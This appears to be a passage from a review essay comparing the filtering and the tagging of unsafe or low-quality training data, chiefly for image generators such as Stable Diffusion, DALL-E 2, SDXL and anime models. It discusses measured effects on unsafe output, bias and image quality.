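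Later work also uses failures, though it doesn't always tag them. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) argues for training agents on the failed attempts of stronger models, and *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) argues similarly for training on faulty reasoning.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) instead uses a teacher model to turn failures into new training examples. The teacher receives the task, the failed trajectory and the reason for the failure, then writes examples that teach the missing skill. These must show which tools to use and in what order, how to recover from a useless step and when to stop looking for evidence, without giving away the answer. The teacher must also vary the situations so that the agent learns a general procedure. The agent never imitates the failed actions, but what it learns depends on the teacher diagnosing the failure correctly.

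A failure label may also influence a model less than the failed action next to it does. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, showed six small language models a tool call or program that had just failed and its result. The models' probability of repeating the failed action, measured against a fixed set of alternatives, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

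Gumaan tested prompts rather than training data, and the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters. But the result resembles the leakage in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, where a list of email addresses in the prompt outweighed the "good" tag. It is a reason to be careful with trajectories that contain a failed call followed by a success, since an agent trained to produce the success has the failed call in its context.

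## Removing unsafe images from the training data of open image generators

Image generators learn from captioned images to draw what a user describes. Unlike robot recordings, images from the web don't come with a measure of success, so developers again have to rely on classifiers. One of the best-known filters is the one Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022 for anyone to download.

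### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

The training images came from LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned web images. The nonprofit LAION described the list as uncurated, but supplied safety tags from its own classifier so that developers could select a "safe" subset. The classifier gives each image a score called punsafe, roughly the estimated probability that the image is explicit. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company removed images scoring above 0.1. If the scores were accurate probabilities, about nine in ten of the images just above 0.1 would not be explicit.

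Users soon complained that the new model drew people badly. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company did not publish a count of the images of people it had removed.

Stability AI released version 2.1 within weeks. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card*, the company trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold and then 155,000 steps at 0.98, which removes only images that the classifier is almost sure are unsafe. Stability AI reported fewer false positives and better anatomy and hands. It said the filter still removed adult content, though probably much less than before. When LAION (2024) later removed most adult images from a version of its dataset, it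 chose a threshold of 0.45 after looking at samples.

The thresholds and the drop in the number of people are documented. The usual explanation for the bad figures, which Weights & Biases repeated when version 2.1 came out, is that the model had seen too few people to draw them well. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it separately from the other changes. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that guide the image network, and version 2.1 had more training as well as a looser filter. To isolate the filter's effect, Stability AI would have had to train two models that differed only in the filter threshold, one at 0.1 and the other at 0.98.

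Users could easily blame the wrong change. Some complained that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a game artist, to a prompt no longer had the desired effect, and concluded that Stability AI had removed artists' work from the data. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied this and said that the old encoder, made by OpenAI, had been trained on many pictures by artists and of celebrities, while the new one had not.

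Some users also called the filter censorship. Mostaque replied that they could fine-tune the model on adult images themselves, and that adding content to a model is much easier than removing it.

### Women in DALL-E 2's training data

OpenAI gave the same reason for very strictly filtering the training data of DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. It wanted to remove all the violent and sexual images, even if that meant removing many harmless ones. The filters removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

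OpenAI checked the filters by training two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced explicit and graphic content less often. But given the prompt "a ceo", it produced images of almost only men, while the unfiltered copy produced more men than women.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suspected that the original data may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. The counts imply that the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 9% (0.86/0.94 = 0.91). That seems too small to explain the near disappearance of female CEOs, so the filters may have removed some kinds of pictures at a much higher rate than average, or the example may be unusually striking.

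OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining images show cats. Counting each dog image twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used the weight

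$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so each dog image gets a weight of 1.5 and each cat image gets 0.75.

This reweighting works only if the classifier is fairly crude. Every image that survived the filter is in both the filtered and unfiltered datasets. If the filter removed 5% of the images, a perfect classifier would give every survivor the same weight, 0.95, so the reweighting would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognize broad categories but could not reproduce the filter's exact decisions.

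With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values. A GLIDE model fine-tuned with them also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples. But the method only restores the balance of the original data, in which CEOs were already mostly men, and can't recover what the deleted images showed. OpenAI also loosened the filters for the next model. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this provided more training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

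### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION tried to filter out illegal images before it released LAION-5B, but some got through. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. The Stable Diffusion models had been trained on parts of LAION-5B. Gizmodo reported 3,226 suspected cases. According to LAION, Thiel confirmed that 1,008 links still worked.

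The investigation relied mainly on hashes, short fingerprints computed from image files. Child-protection organizations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so researchers can find matches without looking at the pictures. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers viewed no abuse content and reported the links so that the images could be taken down.

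LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes and removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million. LAION calls this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound applies only to images already on the organizations' hash lists. Thiel had also used other methods to find new candidates, which outside parties confirmed.

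The cleaned dataset comes in two versions. One leaves out the 1.1% of the original images that have both a classifier score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the caption. The other also leaves out most adult content, which brings the total removed to 3.0%. LAION concluded that current classifiers are not reliable enough on their own to keep out illegal images, and recommends that anyone who collects web images also use the hash lists.

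Cleaning a dataset doesn't change the copies and models that already exist. LAION published its new list partly so that others could delete anything not on it from their copies. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford researchers also wanted legitimate websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

Although tagging might control the model's output well, developers have to remove these images because the images are illegal to keep and record the abuse of real children.

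### Keeping adult content apart from images of children

Removing every abuse image might still not be enough, because generators can combine things they have learned from different pictures. A model can draw a cat in a spacesuit without having seen a picture of one. A model trained on explicit images of adults and ordinary images of children might produce abusive images even if its training data contained none. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, lists training on both kinds of image as a risk, in addition to training on abuse images.

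The usual proposal is to leave children, pornography, or both out of the training data. According to Fortune (2022), Mostaque explained the filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0 by telling users that Stability AI had to prevent the model from generating at least one of the two, because allowing both was a recipe for disaster. Filtering the training data matters most for open models, because their users can switch off any checks on prompts and finished pictures.

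Tagging the two kinds of image would not stop a model from combining them, because it would still learn both. Filtering is limited too, because someone can later train an open model on what the developer removed, and Thorn reports that offenders do this.

The law bars researchers from testing the argument on the material it concerns, but they can use other kinds of content to test its assumption that a generator can make unsafe pictures out of safe parts.

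### A controlled test with more and fewer unsafe images

*No Safe Dose*, whose first author works at the image-generator company Black Forest Labs, provides such a test. Friedrich and colleagues trained copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter generator on different versions of the same 7.94 million captioned images. The classifier LlavaGuard had flagged 96,000 of the images, or 1.2%, for content such as nudity, violence, weapons or self-harm. One version left out all the flagged images. Two others added extra copies of them, raising their share to 5% and 9.6%, and three more were smaller, each a different size.

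Each model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to produce unsafe content, and LlavaGuard judged the results.

| Unsafe share of training images | All training images | Unsafe ones | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe prompts only | Safe prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8 million | 0 | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 96,000 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
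| 5% | 8.2 million | 412,000 | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 829,000 | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 12,100 | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| 1.2% | 100,000 | 1,200 | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 96,000 | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

Training on more unsafe images led to more unsafe output, but only with unsafe prompts, and the effect leveled off after unsafe images reached 5% of the training data. With safe prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe regardless of that share, so people who don't ask for unsafe images would not notice the difference.

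When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 20.6% of the model's output was unsafe, compared with 16.6% when none were. Friedrich and colleagues call the step from 1.2% to 20.6% a 17-fold amplification, which is misleading given the 16.6% baseline and the fact that nine tenths of the prompts asked for unsafe content. On the unsafe prompts, filtering the dataset as they collected it lowered unsafe output from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by about a fifth. The reduction of about 10 points that they report is relative to the dataset with 5% unsafe images.

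The 4-point difference seems to be real. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on the filtered data and five on the original data. The filtered models' average rates of unsafe output ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, all lower than the rate for any model trained on the original data.

Unsafe output increased much more in some categories than in others. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original dataset, but weapon images in the output rose by only 0.8 points between the 0% and 9.6% models. Nudity rose by 2.4 points and violence by 2.1, although both were less common in the data. Hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. Perhaps a model must be trained on nudity to draw it accurately but can produce a hateful scene by combining ordinary people and objects.

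### The share of unsafe images or their number

Two of the datasets in the table contain the same 96,000 unsafe images. Training on the dataset of 7.9 million images led to 20.6% unsafe output, and training on the dataset of 1 million led to 26.2%. When the share of unsafe images stayed at 1.2%, reducing the dataset from 7.9 million images to 1 million made no significant difference. The share of unsafe images therefore mattered more than their number. The 4chan experiment had not shown which of the two matters more for text.

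This is partly because every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million images counting repeats. About 310,000 of those were unsafe at a share of 1.2%, and about 2.5 million at 9.6%, regardless of the dataset's size. The model with the smaller dataset trained on each unsafe image about 26 times and the other model about 3 times, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the unsafe share from the effect of the total number of times a model trained on unsafe images.

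Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained another model for twice as long on data with 0.6% unsafe images. This doubled the total number of unsafe images in its training, but its rate of unsafe output stayed nearly the same (18.4% and 18.8%). The result suggests that the share of unsafe images, rather than their number, causes the unsafe output, though it comes from a single training run. This is also what we would expect from the imitation objective.

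This means a larger dataset doesn't make a given percentage of unsafe images less harmful, at least between 1 million and 8 million images. The dataset of 100,000 images did worse than its percentage of unsafe images would predict, perhaps because it had too little variety.

### Unsafe pictures from safe parts

Even with no flagged images in the training data, 16.6% of the output was unsafe. The filter might have missed many images, so Friedrich and colleagues built a stricter one that kept an image only if four different classifiers all labeled it safe. It removed another 14.7% of the data, but unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. They also trained a model on 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard had labeled safe, and 23.1% of its output was unsafe.

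Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model composes unsafe pictures from parts that are harmless on their own, such as a person, a knife and a red liquid. When they generated 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe one, 40% sometimes did and 2% always did. This explanation is plausible, and it supports the case for keeping adult content apart from images of children. But they reached it by ruling out alternatives and did not trace any unsafe picture back to its parts.

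Classifier error could also account for some of the 13.6%. For the model trained without flagged images, four classifiers gave unsafe rates from 9.2% to 19.3%. LlavaGuard also seems to classify some badly drawn pictures as unsafe. A quarter of the way through training, it classified 33.5% of that model's output as unsafe, compared with 15.6% at the end on the same prompts, although the model had seen no flagged images in between. But all four classifiers rated this model safer than the one trained on the original data, so the benefit of filtering is more certain than the exact amount of unsafe output that remains.

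Changing the text encoder helped more than filtering. The table shows the unsafe output with three encoders.

| Text encoder | Original data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma, the default | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe concepts. With unfiltered data, it led to less unsafe output than the default encoder, T5-Gemma, did with filtered data, and combining SafeCLIP with filtering worked best. Part of the gain over T5-Gemma comes from SafeCLIP's different design, so comparing SafeCLIP with CLIP is the fairest test of the safety training. That difference was about 5 points on filtered data. Friedrich and colleagues did not combine SafeCLIP with the strictest filter, so we don't know how much the two together could reduce unsafe output.

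### After fine-tuning on harmless pictures

Developers usually fine-tune a generator after pretraining, often to make its pictures more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,000 high-quality images that all four classifiers labeled safe, and unsafe output rose in every model.

| Unsafe share in pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
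| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The unsafe rate of the model pretrained without flagged images rose by 8.7 points, the largest increase among these four models. The advantage of removing the original 1.2% shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, harmless fine-tuning did not bring filtered knowledge back in language models. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes pictures more realistic, so the judge recognizes more of them as unsafe. If so, the model may have been generating the same scenes less convincingly before fine-tuning.

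SafeCLIP, a safer encoder, did not prevent the rise either. In a shorter version of the fine-tuning, unsafe output rose from 9.2% to 18.6% with SafeCLIP and from 15.8% to 24.5% with the default encoder, so the gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 6.6 to 5.9 percentage points.

### Picture quality and the missing tagged model

Filtering had almost no effect on the quality of the pictures. FID, a common measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, was 28.1 with filtered data and 27.9 with the original data (lower is better). A measure of how well pictures match their captions also barely changed.

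The users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 may still have been right. The filter here removed only 1.2% of the images. The scores are averages over everyday scenes and don't measure anatomy or how often women appear, so they could miss the faults people noticed in the earlier models. The main experiments also used synthetic images from other generators, such as Midjourney, which may contain fewer awkward poses and borderline cases than photographs from the web.

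Friedrich and colleagues did not train a model on tagged images. They could have kept all 7.94 million, added "safe" or "unsafe" to the captions, and asked for "safe" pictures in the test. In theory, such a model would then imitate the same images as the filtered one, so it might compose unsafe pictures from safe parts just as often. It would also have learned what "unsafe" looks like, so a developer could put that tag in Stable Diffusion's negative prompt, which tells the model what to leave out. But anyone who downloaded the model could move the tag to the ordinary prompt to request unsafe pictures.

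## Labelling images by size, quality and rating instead of removing them

Blur is easier to label than an unsafe scene because almost nobody who uses an image generator wants blurry pictures. Stability AI labeled small, blurry training images for SDXL, its 2023 successor to Stable Diffusion 2.1. It also trained three models on one dataset: one without the small images, one with them unlabeled, and one with them labeled.

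### Small images in SDXL

Developers usually train an image generator on images of one size, so they have to discard or enlarge the smaller ones. The training data for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 excluded every image with a side under 512 pixels. *SDXL* (Podell, English et al., 2023) reports that even a limit of 256 pixels would discard 39% of its dataset. Enlarging the small images avoids this loss but makes them blurry, and the model learns to imitate the blur.

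Podell and colleagues enlarged the images and gave the model each one's original height and width as extra inputs, which lets it associate the blur from enlargement with small sizes. Users can then get a sharper picture by entering a large size. As in Castillo and colleagues' language model, the network receives these inputs separately from the prompt.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted by subject. Removing every photograph with a side under 512 pixels left 70,000, or about 5%. Inception Score, one of the two measures in the table, is higher when a classifier confidently recognizes the subjects of the generated images and those subjects vary.

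| Training data | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Small images removed | 43.84 | 110.64 |
| All images, no size labels | 39.76 | 211.50 |
| All images, size labels, asked for 512 × 512 | 36.53 | 215.34 |

The labeled model beat the filtered one on both measures, but much of its advantage came from keeping the images. Keeping them without labels accounted for 4.1 points of the 7.3-point improvement in FID and nearly all of the gain in Inception Score. Podell and colleagues think the filtered model overfitted its small dataset and that blurry output worsened the unlabeled model's FID.

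This is the most direct comparison of filtering and tagging among the image generators, but the conditions favored tagging. The filter removed about 95% of the data, whereas the one in *No Safe Dose* removed 1.2%, so tagging there would keep far less extra data. Size labels are also always right because they come from the image file, while a safety classifier makes mistakes. And FID compared the output with the full ImageNet validation set, which presumably includes many small photographs, so the filtered model was scored against a kind of image missing from its training data. That could exaggerate the harm from filtering, but it wouldn't explain why training with size labels gave better results than training on the same data without them.

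Podell and colleagues used the same method for a fault that their own training process introduced. Developers often crop training images at random to make them square, and earlier versions of Stable Diffusion learned from this to draw cats with missing heads. SDXL receives the position of the crop as another pair of numbers. Setting both to zero during generation usually produces a picture with the whole subject in view. Filtering would help little, since most of the original images are fine.

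### How a negative prompt uses the bad examples

SDXL is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. Let x be the noisy image, c the prompt and ε(x, c) the noise that the model predicts. During training, developers leave the caption off some images, so the model also learns ε(x, ∅), its prediction with an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance combines the two predictions:

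$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon(x, \varnothing) + w\,\bigl[\varepsilon(x, c) - \varepsilon(x, \varnothing)\bigr]$$

At w = 1, this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values amplify the prompt's effect, much as a higher β strengthened the effect of the "positive" tag in RECAP's robots. Podell and colleagues used w = 5 in the ImageNet test.

A negative prompt n takes the place of the empty one:

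$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon(x, n) + w\,\bigl[\varepsilon(x, c) - \varepsilon(x, n)\bigr]$$

Each step now moves the picture toward c and away from n. The resulting pictures follow, roughly, a distribution proportional to

$$p(x \mid n) \left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid n)}\right)^{w}$$

Suppose 70% of the model's pictures for "a cat" are sharp, compared with 60% for an empty prompt and 10% for "low quality". With w = 2, the share of sharp cat pictures rises to 78% with no negative prompt and to 98% with "low quality" as the negative prompt.

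A negative prompt such as "low quality" works only if the model has learned what low-quality pictures look like. If a filter has removed those pictures, the phrase has no clear meaning for the model, and steering away from it does little. The earlier Bayes' rule comparison of filtering and tagging leaves out negative prompts, which also use what the model learned from the examples labeled "bad". Making negative prompts effective may be tagging's clearest advantage over filtering in image generation.

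### Quality scores from illustration sites

Models for anime and cartoon illustration make the most extensive use of quality tags. Many of them are trained on Danbooru, a site where volunteers have uploaded and tagged more than eight million images. The tags describe characters, objects and artists, and each image also has a user score and a content rating. Developers put this information into the training captions, so a user can ask for a well-rated picture much as a CTRL user could ask for a five-star review.

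NovelAI, a company with closed image models, trained SDXL further on about six million tagged images. In *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3*, Ossa, Doğan and colleagues (2024) describe giving less weight to images with overly common tags and more to images with rare ones. The model worked well at guidance strengths of 3.5 to 5, below the 7.5 usually recommended for SDXL, and they take this as a sign of better labels.

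In *Illustrious*, Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) adopted NovelAI's fixed order of tags for an open model. They assigned quality tags by score rank, labelling the lowest 8% of images "worst quality" and the top 8% "masterpiece". Because typical scores varied over time and between content ratings, they ranked images within a moving window rather than across the whole dataset. They kept comics and crude drawings that other developers usually remove, and report that this lets the model imitate rare styles, such as MS Paint drawings. But they removed images smaller than 768 × 768 pixels, the kind of filter that Podell and colleagues had avoided.

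Pony Diffusion's developer, who goes by AstraliteHeart, did not trust the sites' scores. *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion* explains that users vote for content as well as quality, so explicit pictures and favorite characters score higher. So AstraliteHeart rated about 20,000 images by hand from 1 to 5. A small network learned to predict these ratings from the output of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and scored the remaining images. The best images got the tag "score_9", the next best "score_8", and so on.

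Many characters and objects have too few good pictures for the simpler approach of training only on the best images. Even so, Pony Diffusion V6 combined tagging with heavy filtering. According to AstraliteHeart's *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, the model used 2.6 million images selected from about 10 million. The tags stop at "score_4" because training on worse images would have cost too much. The guide to score_9 therefore warns that the tags are less useful in negative prompts, since they can't push the output away from very bad images. It gives no measurements, but the guidance formula would predict this.

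Newer models have kept the tags. Cagliostro Research Lab's *Animagine XL 4.0* (2025), trained on 8.4 million images, has one set of tags from "worst quality" to "masterpiece" and another from "low score" to "high score". Its recommended negative prompt even includes "average score". CircleStone Labs' two-billion-parameter model *Anima* has tags based on human scores and nine levels from Pony V7's scoring network. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima Receives Turbo v1.0 and Aesthetic v1.0* (2026), two refined versions were released in July 2026. For the Aesthetic version, CircleStone Labs fine-tuned the base model on only high-quality images and removed the quality tags from their captions. The model therefore learns broadly from tagged data before getting its default style from filtered data.

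### Faults in the quality tags

Quality tags also teach the model the preferences of the person or system that assigned the scores. *Long path to V7 and beyond*, PurpleSmartAI's account of developing Pony V7, says that CLIP can rate pictures differently from people, and attributes much of the odd contrast and plastic-looking shading in early AI art to this difference. The guide to score_9 advises users who want a particular style to try omitting the score tags. CircleStone Labs advises against using score tags with Anima-Aesthetic because they can push its pictures into "slop territory".

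A quality tag can also make explicit pictures more likely. Suppose half the images in a dataset are explicit, and voters put 12% of these in the top group, tagged "masterpiece", but only 4% of the others. Three quarters of the "masterpiece" images are then explicit, and a user who asks only for quality will tend to get explicit pictures. *Animagine XL 3.1* took the content rating into account when assigning quality tags to get a more balanced distribution. Illustrious's moving window and AstraliteHeart's hand rankings also address this bias.

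AstraliteHeart labelled the best images in Pony V6's training data with a string of six tags, from "score_9" and "score_8_up" down to "score_4_up", so that users could ask for everything above a certain quality. But the model learned to respond to the whole string, and "score_9" alone had a much weaker effect. AstraliteHeart noticed the fault more than halfway through a training run of about three months, too late to correct it, so users had to paste the whole string into their prompts.

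V7, released in 2025, fixed the string but had a more serious problem. Its model card, *pony-v7-base*, warns that special tags are much weaker than in V6 and that "score_9" doesn't always improve a picture. The word "portrait" could force a photographic style even when the style tags specified another. V7 uses T5 instead of CLIP as its text encoder, and its captions are long and detailed. AstraliteHeart suspects that the model didn't learn to separate style from content, but has not found a definite cause. Separate encoders for style and quality didn't help much unless they were present from very early in training. This resembles the leakage in Korbak and colleagues' language models. SDXL's size inputs don't compete with the prompt in this way because they aren't part of it.

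### Rating tags for explicit content

The same models use tags for content ratings. Animagine XL 4.0 and Anima use "safe", "sensitive", "nsfw" and "explicit", while PurpleSmartAI's *Pony Diffusion V6* uses "rating_safe", "rating_questionable" and "rating_explicit". Pony Diffusion V6's training data has roughly equal numbers of images for each rating, so a model that fitted it perfectly would draw an explicit picture about a third of the time if nothing in the prompt indicated the content.

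Rating tags matter because an innocent prompt can still be ambiguous. *Captioning and prompting primer for V7* says that Pony models sometimes produce inappropriate images for ambiguous prompts, and recommends rating tags to prevent this. But it warns that the rest of the prompt may overpower V7's special tags, including the ratings. This is worse for a "safe" tag than for a quality tag, because the user can get explicit content they had tried to avoid rather than just an uglier picture.

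Developers often drop random tags from captions during training so that the model can work from short prompts, but this can also lead the model to produce explicit images when users haven't asked for them. Suppose 20 of 100 images have the tag "explicit", and developers drop it from half of those images' captions. Of the 90 captions without the tag, 10 belong to explicit images, so a model that fits the data perfectly will produce explicit images for 11% of prompts that omit the tag. Park and colleagues noticed that Illustrious occasionally produced provocative images for this reason, and stopped dropping the provocative tags. In the example, this would lower the 11% to zero if volunteers had labeled every image correctly.

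Park and colleagues, assessing their own model, say that users could then effectively prevent inappropriate pictures by leaving such tags out or controlling them through guidance. The model cards for Pony V6, Animagine XL 4.0 and Anima list the rating tags but give no indication of how often explicit pictures appear under "safe". According to Anima's card, the model may generate undesired content, especially from short prompts. The card recommends detailed prompts with suitable safety tags in both the positive and negative prompts.

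Putting "explicit" in the negative prompt shouldn't have any effect in Anima-Turbo, the version CircleStone Labs recommends starting with. Turbo runs at a guidance strength of w = 1, where the two terms with n in the guidance formula cancel out. The user therefore has to rely on "safe" in the ordinary prompt.

Even a perfectly reliable rating tag would protect only users who want to avoid explicit pictures. A user who wants them can put "explicit" in the prompt and "safe" in the negative prompt, and guidance will strengthen that request just as it strengthens the opposite one. Tags on an open-weight model leave that choice to the user, whereas Stable Diffusion 2.0's filter made explicit pictures harder to get. The success of quality tags is little evidence of whether rating tags can prevent misuse, because nearly everyone wants "masterpiece" and nobody needs to be stopped from asking for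 "worst quality".

PurpleSmartAI relies on tags for adult content, which it is willing to let users request, but says it filtered out explicit content involving underage characters. For artists' styles, it keeps the pictures but removes the artists' names from the captions, so users can't request an artist by name. V7 instead has tags for about 1,800 groups of similar styles, each meant to cover several artists. In contrast, Anima has artist tags, and Park and colleagues argue that naming artists is more honest than hiding whose work a model learned from. Removing a label makes a style harder to request without removing what the model learned about it. This would work less well for explicit content, which users can describe in ordinary words.

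### Using poor images only at some noise levels

A developer can also train a model on poor images without giving the user a tag to choose. Diffusion models learn to remove noise at many levels, from faint grain to almost pure noise. At high noise levels they learn the overall composition of a picture, and at low levels the fine detail. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (Daras, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) uses each poor image only at the noise levels where its faults don't matter.

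Under heavy noise, a blurry photograph looks the same as a sharp one, so it can teach composition without teaching blur. To find out how much noise is enough, Daras and colleagues train a classifier to tell noisy good images from noisy poor ones. Let B be a set of known poor images, x_t one of them at noise level t, and C(x_t, t) the classifier's estimate of the probability that the image is good. The lowest usable noise level is then

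$$t_{\min} = \inf\Bigl\{\, t : \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} \mathbb{E}\bigl[C(x_t, t)\bigr] > \tau \Bigr\}$$

where τ is just under 0.5, the value at which the classifier can only guess. In one example with slightly blurred images and τ = 0.45, this happened once the noise had a standard deviation of 1.64. The classifier can also set a separate level for each image. A good picture that ended up among the poor ones can then still be useful at most noise levels, so a labeling mistake does less harm than it would under a filter.

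Poor or unusual images can also help at very low noise levels. Removing faint noise from a patch of fur requires only the surrounding pixels, so a synthetic picture with a badly composed animal may still have useful fur. A second classifier, which takes only small crops as input, finds the highest noise level at which this holds. At intermediate noise levels, the model has to train on fewer images, because the noise is too weak to hide the faults and the model needs patches large enough to show them.

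Daras and colleagues report state-of-the-art FID on ImageNet, and better quality and more variety in a text-to-image model. The smallest ImageNet model did not improve when run without guidance. Its FID against the training images was 3.59, compared with 3.57 for the baseline. The method also suits some faults better than others. Blur affects fine detail, which a little noise hides, but fog, wrong colors and missing areas remain visible under much heavier noise. The method uses images with the worst faults at almost none of the noise levels, which in effect filters them out.

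Unsafe content would probably be among the difficult cases. Nudity and violence depend largely on how bodies and objects are arranged, which a model learns at high noise levels, where this method makes the most use of blurry images. A classifier could probably still recognize many such scenes under heavy noise, so those images would contribute little except small patches of texture. Daras and colleagues designed the method to improve image quality and variety, and a developer who used it for safety would be doing something close to filtering.
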